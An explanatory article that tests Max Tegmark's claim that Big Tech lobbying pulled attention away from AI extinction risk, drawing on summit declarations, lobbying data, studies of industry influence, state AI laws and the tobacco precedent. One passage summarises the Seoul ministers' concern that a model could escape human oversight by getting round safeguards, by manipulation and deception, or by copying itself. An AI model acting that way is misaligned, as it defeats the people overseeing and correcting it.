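# Max Tegmark's claim that Big Tech lobbying distracted the world from AI extinction risk

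## What Tegmark said in Seoul, and whether attention had shifted

In May 2024 the physicist Max Tegmark told the Guardian that lobbying by large technology companies had distracted policymakers from extinction risk, the risk that artificial intelligence (AI) kills all humans. He expected this to delay strict rules for the companies that build the most powerful systems, much as the tobacco industry had delayed rules on smoking. Critics of the same companies more often make the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction draws attention away from the damage AI already does, such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and that the industry benefits.

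Tegmark (2023), in *AI Insight Forum*, a written statement for the US Senate, described himself as a professor of physics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and as co-founder and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an independent non-profit. In March 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4, FLI published an open letter calling on AI laboratories to pause work for six months on anything more powerful than that model, but no pause followed. Fortune (2023) named Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio among the letter's backers. One of the letter's questions, quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), was "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?"

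Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Popular Science's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning*, more than 350 people signed, among them Geoffrey Hinton, who shared computing's Turing Award with Bengio, and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI.

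The United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea and the UK co-hosted the second in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Tegmark attended the Seoul summit and spoke to the Guardian there.

### The interview and its four premises

Alex Hern's interview with Tegmark appeared on 25 May, three days after the summit closed. Tegmark compared the state of AI with the state of nuclear physics in 1942, when Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor with a self-sustaining chain reaction. The reactor removed a major obstacle to building a nuclear weapon, and the United States tested a bomb less than three years later. Times News (2024), in a separate account of the interview, reported that Tegmark saw a similar warning in AI models that pass the Turing test, meaning that a person talking with one cannot tell it is a machine. On this view, a chatbot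 that passes for human may be harmless itself but still be a sign that systems beyond human control are close. Bengio had told reporters a year earlier that the newest models already passed the test.

The comparison explains why Tegmark sees the risk as urgent better than it proves his point. Physicists in 1942 had a theory of how to get from the reactor to the bomb. There is no comparable theory of how AI would go from fluent conversation to escaping human control, so any estimate of how long that would take is a guess.

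Tegmark complained that the discussion in Seoul had moved from extinction to a much broader idea of safety. Two facts in the interview support this. Only one of three "high-level" groups dealt with safety directly, and it looked at the "full spectrum" of risks. Tegmark blamed industry lobbying. *Notes on the AI Seoul Summit*, a newsletter published the same month by his organisation, the Future of Life Institute, called this a "distract-and-delay" tactic meant to stave off meaningful regulation. According to the newsletter, he also wanted governments to deal with present harms and the larger risks together.

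The argument comes apart into four premises:

1. The attention of policymakers moved away from extinction risk.
2. Industry lobbying caused the move.
3. The move delays strict regulation.
4. The delay could last until it is too late.

Tegmark has been fairly specific about what he means by strict regulation. In a 2023 interview with TIME, he proposed an agency, modelled on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose experts would have to approve potentially dangerous AI products before a company could launch them.

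The later premises depend on the first, because if attention never shifted away from extinction risk, there was no shift for lobbying to cause. Attention could also have shifted without lobbying causing it, since governments have their own reasons for preferring to talk about growth.

### What the governments wrote

The natural starting point for judging whether attention had shifted is the text that 28 countries and the European Union agreed at the first summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential". Its strongest phrase is "serious, even catastrophic, harm", which the signatories thought could be deliberate or accidental. They wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning systems that do something other than what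 people want. They singled out cybersecurity and biotechnology. But earlier in the text they listed fairness, bias, privacy and deceptive content, and called all of these issues "critically important".

So extinction was never the official subject, even at the high point. Readers who already feared it could take "catastrophic" to include it, while others could sign without endorsing that fear. But Bletchley did change the balance. *The AI Seoul Summit*, an assessment from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described it as a distinct shift from the earlier focus on "AI ethics" in policy circles. That shift, the baseline for Tegmark's claim, was about six months old when he made it.

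The texts produced at Seoul give conflicting evidence on whether attention had shifted. The leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed the first, the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), on 21 May. It does not mention catastrophe, severe harm or loss of control. The leaders wrote of a "broad range of risks" and treated safety, innovation and inclusivity as "inter-related goals". Much of the rest concerns human rights, the digital divide, sustainable development and cooperation with bodies such as the UN and the G7. The declaration is clearly softer than the Bletchley text, and Tegmark is right about this document.

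The ministers met the next day and issued a different sort of statement, which the Australian Department of Industry reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that "severe risks" could come from a model able to help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or from one with the ability or tendency to escape human oversight. They said a model might escape oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation", in which a system copies and changes itself without human approval. They also acknowledged the need to prevent "misalignment", in which a system's aims differ from those its makers intended.

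The Seoul text describes something closer to what Tegmark fears than anything in the Bletchley text. People who take extinction risk seriously mostly expect it to arise in a similar way, from a system that deceives its operators, spreads and resists correction. At Bletchley the governments had given the matter half a sentence about "issues of control". The Seoul text replaced "catastrophic" with "severe", but it described much more exactly how things could go wrong. Although the weaker word suggests a retreat, the more exact description seems a better guide to whether there was progress, because officials can test a model for deception or self-copying but not for extinction.

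The ministers also agreed to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK government's announcement, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, said this was the first time countries had agreed to do so. The thresholds would mark the point at which a model's abilities would pose severe risks without mitigation. The governments aimed to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France. China had joined the Bletchley Declaration and took part in the Seoul discussions, but it did not sign the ministers' statement.

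The companies' own promises are the hardest evidence to reconcile with Tegmark's claim. Sixteen firms, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung Electronics and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. According to a UK government press release, each firm would publish a framework for measuring the risks of its frontier models and define the level at which a severe risk became "intolerable". If a firm could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". The industry would probably not have needed to make that promise if it had driven severe risks off the agenda.

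It was a voluntary promise, though, and the firms were to set the thresholds themselves, with input from governments "as appropriate". Mark Brakel, FLI's director of policy, said that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". That is a reasonable objection, but it concerns premise 3, since it is about the lack of a law and presupposes that the summit paid attention to severe risks.

### One group in three

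The claim about the three high-level groups is hard to reconcile with the official record. The UK government's published programme, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), lists one session for leaders and two for ministers. The first ministerial session, titled "action to strengthen AI safety", covered serious risks, the work of national AI safety institutes and the interim findings of an international scientific report. The second included energy use, labour markets, mass-produced misinformation and bias. Safety was therefore the topic of one of the two ministerial sessions, and the count becomes one in three only if the leaders' session is treated as a separate group on some other topic. But that session included reports from participants on how they were making their models safe.

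The number three may instead have come from the summit's priorities, which the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* lists as safety, innovation and inclusivity. The ministers' statement has a section on each, and the safety section is the longest. South Korea also ran a parallel event on the second day, the AI Global Forum. In *Opening Remarks*, the foreign minister, Cho (2024), asked participants there to align on the same three priorities. That forum had a "high-level roundtable" in the morning, according to Asia Business Daily's *One Day Before the 'AI Seoul Summit'*, so the groups in the Guardian's account may have belonged to it, though the official descriptions don't settle this.

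"Full spectrum" is easier to trace. The ministers open their section on safety by calling it "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". The quotation is accurate, but paragraphs on weapons and on escape from human oversight follow almost immediately, so the phrase introduces the severe risks rather than replacing them.

Observers at the time disagreed about the overall effect. The Star's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit* (2024) reported that safety was "front and centre" of the agenda and named AI's ability to dodge human control among the dangers under discussion. CSIS was less enthusiastic, seeing "some merit" in the criticism that extra topics had diluted what made Bletchley unique. It also noted lower attendance and somewhat less news coverage, which it attributed to the event's billing as a "mini summit". But it counted as gains that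 Japan, South Korea and Canada had announced safety institutes to join those of the US and the UK, and that ten countries and the EU had signed a statement of intent for such institutes to work together.

Tegmark's first premise is a fair description of safety's share of the programme, which shrank from a whole summit to somewhere between a third and a half of one. But it describes the work on severe risks poorly, because that work grew within the smaller share.

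### Paris, India and Washington

Tegmark's premise that attention had shifted fits the next summit, in Paris, much better. French officials told CSIS in 2024 that safety would be only one of five topics there, and France left the word out of the title of the February 2025 meeting, the AI Action Summit. In July 2025, Brookings wrote that policymakers had moved away from existential risks in Paris "despite a focus on AI safety" at the 2023 and 2024 conferences. That account puts the shift about nine months later than Tegmark did, after Seoul, so his claim works better as a warning than as a description of what had already happened.

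Brookings, for its part, welcomed the move. It judged general intelligence in machines to be remote and thought that officials with limited resources should spend them on more urgent harms. It also observed that policymakers tended to dismiss the larger fears as "overblown and speculative", an explanation for the shift that needs no lobbyists. (Meta is a general donor to the institution, which discloses this and states that donations do not influence its findings.)

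India hosted the February 2026 summit in the series, called the AI Impact Summit. The change in titles from "Safety" to "Action" to "Impact" shows how successive hosts wanted to present the subject, though it is weak evidence of what delegates discussed.

In Washington, meanwhile, attention was moving toward existential risk. An article on Democratic Rep. Min's website describes a House roundtable in April 2026 where members raised the use of AI in war and its energy demands before the talk turned to existential fears. The same month, Tegmark joined a panel that Senator Bernie Sanders convened at the Capitol. In its coverage of the panel, Responsible Statecraft reported that existential fears were growing both on the left and among Donald Trump's supporters, and cited the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon as an influential voice.

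AI extinction risk drew a burst of attention in September. On the 3rd, Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported the senator's proposal and noted that some still regarded talk of doom as another form of industry hype. Within a week, insiders at Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, had warned publicly that AI could end humanity. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compared this to Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that there was a one-in-ten chance of the next generation of aircraft ending in catastrophe. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quoted a House Democrat who wanted Congress to "act with urgency".

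Some of this turned into legislative work. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were drafting a safety bill. Cruz said he was concerned about catastrophic biological or nuclear threats, which is narrower than extinction and close to what ministers had written in Seoul. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, also from opposite parties, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own bill.

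Sanders had also arranged a private briefing for senators of both parties on 16 September. *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* (Stan, 2026) listed the speakers as Hinton, Tegmark and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. Three days later, Tegmark told Fox News Digital that he believed lawmakers were taking the risks of AI more seriously (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). By his account, the loss of attention he had described in Seoul was reversing in Washington a little over two years later. He was still asking for an "FDA for AI".

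## What the evidence on AI lobbying shows

Tegmark's second premise is that industry lobbying turned policymakers' attention away from extinction risk. Testing it means asking how much lobbying there was, what the lobbyists wanted, and whether it changed what governments did. US disclosure rules make the amount of lobbying fairly easy to study, but its effect is much harder to study, and most published work doesn't try.

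### How much lobbying there is

Lobbyists in Washington have to disclose their clients and the issues they work on. In *Generative Influence*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) searched five years of these filings for artificial intelligence, data centres and autonomous vehicles. They found that 3,570 people, or 26% of all federal lobbyists, lobbied on at least one of these topics in 2025. In 2022 the figure was 1,332, or 11%.

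Estimates of the money are rougher, because a filing gives one total for all of a client's issues. Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026) put AI lobbying in 2025 at a record of almost $130 million, based on an analysis by its sister service Bloomberg Government. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, published in October 2026 by the watchdog Project On Government Oversight (POGO), tracked OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia. It found that the three companies spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, and about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

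Tanglis and O'Grady report that software and services companies account for 30% of AI lobbyists. That part of their study counts hirings rather than the 3,570 individual lobbyists, so a lobbyist with five clients counts five times. Software and services companies made 1,448 of the 6,110 hirings in 2025, or 24%. The 30% figure appears to leave out clients that are not individual companies, such as trade groups and universities.

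The industry labels also understate the technology sector's share of lobbying, because Meta and Google are classed as media companies. Even so, much of the lobbying comes from firms that don't build AI models. The 30 or so clients with the most AI lobbyists include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic. The hospital association has no obvious interest in whether officials worry about AI extinction risk.

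Most of the AI companies' lobbying spending also came too late to explain what happened at the Seoul summit. If half of POGO's $37 million dates from 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $18.5 million in 2024 and 2025. The summit took place less than five months into that period. At an even rate, they would have spent just under $4 million by then, but their spending was rising, so the real figure is probably lower.

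The older companies already had larger lobbying operations. Drawing on the Financial Times, the Norwegian technology site digi.no reported in *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* that Google spent about $6.5 million on lobbying and Microsoft about $5 million in the first half of 2026, much as in previous years. Big Tech was therefore presumably lobbying at a similar rate before the Seoul summit, though on every issue that concerned it, not just AI.

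The timing of the lobbying also fits poorly with Tegmark's claim. The number of AI lobbyists grew fastest in 2023, by 66%, just as extinction risk was gaining governments' attention. Lobbying then hit new records in 2026, as alarm spread through Congress. If lobbying had driven the subject off the agenda, attention should have fallen as lobbying grew, but roughly the opposite happened. The most likely reason is that public fear of AI draws governments' attention and also leads companies to expect rules, so they hire lobbyists. Lobbying could still have kept attention lower than it would have been without it, but the totals can't show that.

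### What the lobbyists ask for

The best evidence on the industry's aims from around the time of the Seoul summit comes from interviews. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, held 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024, between the first two summits. The experts came from government, research and civil society, and the researchers did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most for AI.

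Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, more than any other method. It means influencing which problems officials discuss, and how they frame them, before anyone drafts a rule. Direct advocacy, which includes lobbying, came up in 13. This broadly supports Tegmark's argument, since he complained about a change of subject rather than a particular clause in a law.

The interviewees' examples support Tegmark less, because most are complaints that the industry plays down present harms. Interviewees described companies that warned of an AI race with China and presented safety as a threat to innovation. One AI ethics researcher thought companies kept officials focused on generated text and images while military, police and surveillance uses went ignored. The researcher also complained that firms treated the demographic diversity of generated images as the main test of ethics and neglected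 larger problems.

Wei and colleagues hardly mention extinction risk. The closest they come is a remark that companies promote the views of "builders", engineers who supposedly understand AI too well to fear it. Promoting those views would tend to discredit people like Tegmark. But interviewees also worried that companies were setting the agenda through voluntary safety policies, and one of the paper's examples is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which deals with catastrophic risks. In that case a company was directing officials toward severe risks, on terms it had written itself. The voluntary commitments that companies signed in Seoul follow the same pattern.

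Most of the interviewees did not think that industry had already captured US policy. The researchers define regulatory capture as requiring both industry influence and an outcome against the public interest. When the interviewees described what capture might look like, the majority feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed using regulation to affect competition. On this point the interviewees were closer to Tegmark than to critics who suspect AI companies of wanting strict rules to keep rivals out.

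Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) read 100 news articles for *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They took 25 from a collection that researchers had shared among themselves and 75 from Reuters coverage around the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits. Two people labelled each article using a list of 27 methods of influence, which ranged from lobbying to disregard for existing law. Across the articles, they found 249 instances of these methods.

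The most common argument used to justify this influence was that regulation stifles innovation, which appeared in 16% of the articles. Complaints about red tape appeared in 15%, and appeals to national interest came third. None of the 11 recurring arguments concerns extinction. One of the 27 methods, playing down risks or harms, could include dismissing extinction risk, but it covers every kind of harm.

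The study is a weak test of Tegmark's claim, and it explicitly does not try to measure how much capture occurs or what causes it. Only 16 of its 100 articles come from the months around Seoul. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles that researchers had picked out but in only 3% of the Reuters ones, perhaps because news agencies seldom see it. In 35 articles, the two readers' first labels had no method in common, though they later agreed on a final set. With those caveats, the number of methods per article was about two around both Bletchley and Seoul and rose to about three around Paris, which fits the summit record, where the clear break came in Paris.

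Both studies describe something closer to opposition to rules than to distraction from extinction risk. Companies can argue that regulation will hold back innovation against any rule, whether it concerns bias or human survival. Distraction would mean drawing officials' attention to something else. Talk of a race with China may qualify, because it shifts attention from the dangers of AI to the danger of having too little of it. But it draws attention away from privacy and jobs just as well, so it gives no reason to think that extinction risk was the target.

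### What the lobbying changed

The European Union's AI Act is the best case for studying how lobbying affected an actual law. TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3, its language model at the time, was not in itself a high-risk system. The company wanted the heavier requirements to apply to risky uses of such models. Later, according to European interviewees who spoke to Wei and colleagues, companies tried to widen an exemption for open-source models and raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as advanced. The French company Mistral sought a provision that would have exempted it, with help from Cédric O, a former minister.

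Yet the Act does regulate general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most powerful. The EU's member states gave it final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened. The Act's preamble lists loss of control and self-replication among the risks to consider. So the companies fought these provisions and probably weakened them, but failed to keep the subject out of the law. Industry also took part in drafting the code of practice that fills in the details for general-purpose models. Birhane and colleagues cite an account of how each draft weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. If industry pressure produced that result, it lowered the priority of present harms and left the severe risks in place, which is the reverse of what Tegmark describes.

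California's bill SB 1047 came closer to the kind of law Tegmark wants. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to guard against catastrophic harms, such as help with weapons of mass destruction, and to keep the ability to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. After amendments, Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed it in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings.

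Industry pressure may well have influenced the veto, though some prominent Democrats and academics also opposed the bill. But the case doesn't show distraction, since California's politicians had spent months arguing about catastrophic risk and a majority of legislators had voted to act on it. It fits Tegmark's third premise, about delay, much better than his second.

The delay in California lasted about a year. A narrower law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Illinois's SB 315, passed in July 2026, adds annual independent audits from 2028. None of these laws goes as far as Tegmark's "FDA for AI". Lobbying seems to have influenced how strict the laws were more than whether states passed them.

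Tanglis and O'Grady conclude that the surge in lobbyists has "effectively throttled" federal regulation, but their data can't establish that. Although Congress had passed no major AI law by early 2026, it fails to legislate on many subjects, and a count of lobbyists can't show what it would have done without them. Opponents of state regulation also didn't get everything they wanted. Senator Ted Cruz tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI in 2025, and President Trump then tried to do much the same by executive order.

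### The 2026 elections

By 2026 AI companies and their investors were also funding election campaigns, mostly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums so long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Published totals cover different things. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, gives $250 million for crypto and AI together, but about $170 million of that was crypto money. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports $79 million for AI super PACs alone, across 68 House and Senate seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) gives a higher figure, over $180 million, but it measures what AI companies and donors gave, including to groups that don't disclose their donors, rather than what super PACs spent on races.

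All three AI totals include money from two opposed camps. Leading the Future, whose donors include OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran in a Democratic congressional primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

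The result shows the limits of this money. The candidate Leading the Future spent against lost, but the winner had taken up the same issue. After that the AI groups became more cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated a week before the November election that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest sum spent on such a race, $4.8 million, went to support a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost. A campaign contribution can still influence a politician who wins easily, so a poor record in close races doesn't prove that the money had no effect, but it does suggest that the industry could not keep voters from caring about AI.

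### Money on Tegmark's side

Groups that campaign on extinction risk also lobby. FLI pressed the EU to include general-purpose models in the AI Act, and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored SB 1047. Their presence in Washington is small by the measures used for the companies. All non-corporate clients, including unions and universities, made 18% of the AI lobbying hires that Tanglis and O'Grady counted for 2025, and none was among the top 30.

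FLI is nonetheless rich for a campaign group. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave it tokens worth more than $600 million on paper. Comparing that gift with a company's quarterly lobbying filing would be misleading, because it can also fund research grants and public campaigns. But it does show that not all of the companies' critics are short of money.

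In the New York race, the side that wanted more regulation spent nearly twice as much as the other side, although Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability". The pro-regulation side got much of its funding from an AI company, so it is hard to treat the industry as a single force distracting people from severe risks.

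### Other explanations for the shift

Governments had their own reasons to broaden the summits. They compete for AI investment whether or not anyone lobbies them, and a host wants to show off its own industry. Around the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Competition between states had also intensified because, a few weeks earlier, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that rivalled the best American ones.

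It is difficult to separate industry influence from a government's own views. When a minister says that regulation will drive companies abroad, Birhane and colleagues may count it as a government adopting the industry's framing, but the minister may simply believe it. Companies and finance ministries want many of the same things, and a public speech does not show which of them had the idea.

Campaigners on AI's present harms, including some of the companies' fiercest critics, also asked for much of the broader agenda that Tegmark blamed on the companies. On the eve of the Bletchley summit, more than 100 civil-society organisations and individuals signed an open letter calling it a missed opportunity, partly because it gave too much weight to remote existential risks. They wanted attention for workers and communities that AI was already affecting. The Seoul summit's emphasis on inclusivity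 and on the "full spectrum" of risks matches those demands quite closely.

To show that lobbying was decisive in Seoul, Tegmark would need more direct evidence, such as a draft of the declaration with a company's edits or the minutes of a meeting where a company asked the hosts to drop the subject. He offered none in the interview. His second premise is more plausible for Paris, where the hosts were openly seeking investment and the final statement moved much further from safety, but even there governments wanted the change themselves.

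## How well the comparison with tobacco holds

Tegmark offered a comparison with tobacco instead of direct evidence about Seoul. In The Guardian's *Big Tech Has Distracted the World from the Existential Risk of AI* (2024), he said that the first journal articles linking smoking to lung cancer came out in 1955, but regulation took until 1980 because the industry made a "huge push" to distract people. He felt the same was happening with AI.

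Tegmark had already made the comparison in an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin and Harris, 2022). He described tobacco as a case of regulatory capture, in which companies grew rich enough to buy the system meant to restrain them. He placed the research in "the 1950s" and said that policy took "decades", which is vaguer than his later version but more accurate.

### The dates

Both dates Tegmark gave in Seoul are wrong. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, a review of the evidence, traces the first case-control studies of smoking and lung cancer to Germany in 1939 and 1943. A case-control study compares the past habits of people who have a disease with those of people who don't. Few English-speaking scientists noticed the German work, but in 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill published another case-control study, which found a strong association. The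 tobacco companies planned their response in December 1953 and published it in January 1954, a year before his account begins.

Tegmark's end date of 1980 is further off than his start date, because American regulation began well over a decade earlier. In January 1964 a committee advising the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a health hazard, and in 1965 Congress required a warning on every cigarette pack. CDC's *Selected Actions of the U.S. Government Regarding the Regulation of Tobacco Sales* records that from 1967 stations showing cigarette commercials had to donate air time to anti-smoking messages, and that a ban on radio and television advertising followed in 1971.

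From the 1950 research to the first law is 15 years, then, where Tegmark has 25. A defender of the industry could shorten it further. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, the judgment in the US government's case against the companies, dated the scientific consensus to the 1964 report, only a year before Congress acted. (*Molecular mechanisms of the preventable causes of cancer in the United States* puts it ten years earlier.)

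But the 1965 law was largely a victory for the industry, and The New York Times called it "a shocking piece of special-interest legislation". The Federal Trade Commission had issued a tougher rule in 1964 that required warnings in advertisements as well as on packs. According to an account in the Schaffer Library of Drug Policy, the companies got the rule postponed and then persuaded Congress to override it. The law required packs to carry the words "Caution: Cigarette Smoking May Be Hazardous to Your Health". It also barred the commission, the states and local governments from requiring any other label, or any warning in advertisements, until at least 1969.

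Legislation gave the FDA broad powers to regulate tobacco only in 2009, according to HHS's *History of Tobacco Product Litigation*. Since Tegmark wants an "FDA for AI", 2009 is arguably the fairest end date for his comparison. That makes the delay 59 years, more than twice what he claimed.

Tegmark's point therefore holds in a different form. The tobacco industry accepted weak rules early, and those rules blocked stronger ones; it didn't keep all regulation away until 1980. So the passage of some AI laws doesn't refute Tegmark, and it matters a good deal what a new law would stop other authorities from doing. The closest parallel to 1965 would be a weak federal law that overrode the states' AI laws, which is roughly what the super PAC Leading the Future wants.

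### How the tobacco strategy worked

The tobacco companies had good reason to believe the research. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, surveyed 78 scientific papers and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. That December, according to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the heads of the biggest American tobacco companies met the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton at the Plaza Hotel in New York to plan a response. Some of them may have sincerely expected the research to be proved wrong, though that excuse became less believable every year.

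In public, the tobacco companies cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the "Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement the industry ran in more than 400 newspapers on 4 January 1954. The companies told readers that lung cancer had many possible causes and that there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of the causes". The manufacturer Brown & Williamson wrote "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document quoted in SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal*.

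Tobacco companies also paid for science, and this part of their strategy best fits Tegmark's word "distract". *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts how John Hill of Hill & Knowlton convinced the chief executives that supporting research would serve them better than shunning it. The Frank Statement announced a research committee, and by 1986 the committee's successor boasted of more than $130 million in support and nearly 2,600 papers. According to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a comparison of tobacco and technology companies, most of the money went to research unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. Lawyers often chose the projects. They refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous and looked for ones that blamed lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

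The research then supported a case for waiting, because a question still under study seems unsettled. In a 1972 memo quoted by SourceWatch, Fred Panzer of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobby group, described a "holding strategy" that had lasted nearly twenty years. He said it consisted of "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" while presenting more research as the only way to settle the matter. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document, written for a large British tobacco company, as evidence that the firms also promoted voluntary agreements they knew were ineffective in order to prevent binding rules.

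The US government sued the tobacco companies in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler found that in the 1950s they had begun a "joint campaign to falsely deny and distort" the link between smoking and disease, although they recognised it in their own documents. California Healthline's *Federal Judge Rules Against Tobacco Companies* quotes her as finding "overwhelming evidence" that they had broken racketeering law. An appeals court upheld part of the decision in 2009, and the Supreme Court declined to review it a year later, according to the Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies*.

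### How far AI companies have followed it

Nobody has produced an AI company document comparable to Teague's survey. Tegmark told the Guardian that many technology executives were "freaking out" in private, but several of them have said much the same in public. The lack of documents doesn't clear the companies, since the tobacco companies' documents came out only after decades and a great deal of litigation. But without such documents, the charge of concealment, which was central to Kessler's judgment, so far has no support in the case of extinction risk.

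Some industry figures have publicly cast doubt on AI extinction risk. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and one of the three "godfathers" of AI, called fears of an existential threat "preposterously ridiculous" (Fortune, 2023). In October 2026 Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, attacked AI "doomers" and diagnosed a "mass psychosis", according to *Palantir’s CTO claims AI researchers are smoking* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). But two executives' opinions do not amount to a joint campaign, and AI researchers disagree about extinction without companies paying to keep the controversy alive, as tobacco companies did.

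The resemblance is strongest in the calls for more evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that demanding a high standard of proof before regulating can lead governments to neglect certain risks altogether, and that tobacco companies used the same rhetoric around 1965 to delay rules. They propose that the first AI rules should be ones that produce evidence, and list 15 goals for doing so. People who ask for more research are behaving much like Panzer's employers if they oppose the rules that would make it possible, and quite differently if they support them.

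On paper, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul resemble the tobacco industry's voluntary agreements. The tobacco agreements were dishonest because the firms knew they didn't work, but there is no evidence that AI companies believe the same about their own commitments.

### Abdalla and Abdalla on research funding

Tegmark's preferred evidence that technology companies were copying the tobacco industry was the Abdallas' study. He called it one of the most depressing papers he had read in years, and in 2023 he sent it to the journalist David Sirota.

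The Abdallas examined the web pages and CVs of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Of these, 49 had published at least one paper on AI ethics or fairness between January 2015 and April 2020, and 33 of the 49 gave enough information about their funding. Nineteen of the 33, or 58%, had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When the researchers also counted PhD funding and past employment, including internships, the figure rose to 32 of 33, or 97%.

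The sample is small, and the ethicists' funding was similar to that of AI professors as a whole. Among all the professors who worked on AI and had known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received direct money, the same share as among the ethicists. On the broader measure, the figure was 88%, compared with 97% for the ethicists, a difference of about three people in a group of 33. The data show companies paying for AI research generally, with little sign that they were singling out ethicists.

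The Abdallas wrote that they could not prove intent, but argued that funding distorts research whether or not the funder means it to. They had some direct evidence of pressure, including leaked documents in which Google told its own scientists to "strike a positive tone". They also conceded that the analogy was imperfect, partly because a death from smoking is much easier to point to than harm from an algorithm.

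Sirota, in *Big Tech Is The New Big Tobacco*, used the study to explain why universities were promoting AI "with little regard for the potentially catastrophic downsides". The study doesn't support that explanation. The professors it covered were working on fairness and ethics, so if the money softened their work, it protected companies from criticism over present harms. That would support the critics Tegmark disagrees with. Researchers studying extinction risk have taken similar money too. Tegmark himself oversaw $9 million in AI safety grants funded by Elon Musk, who later founded the AI company xAI.

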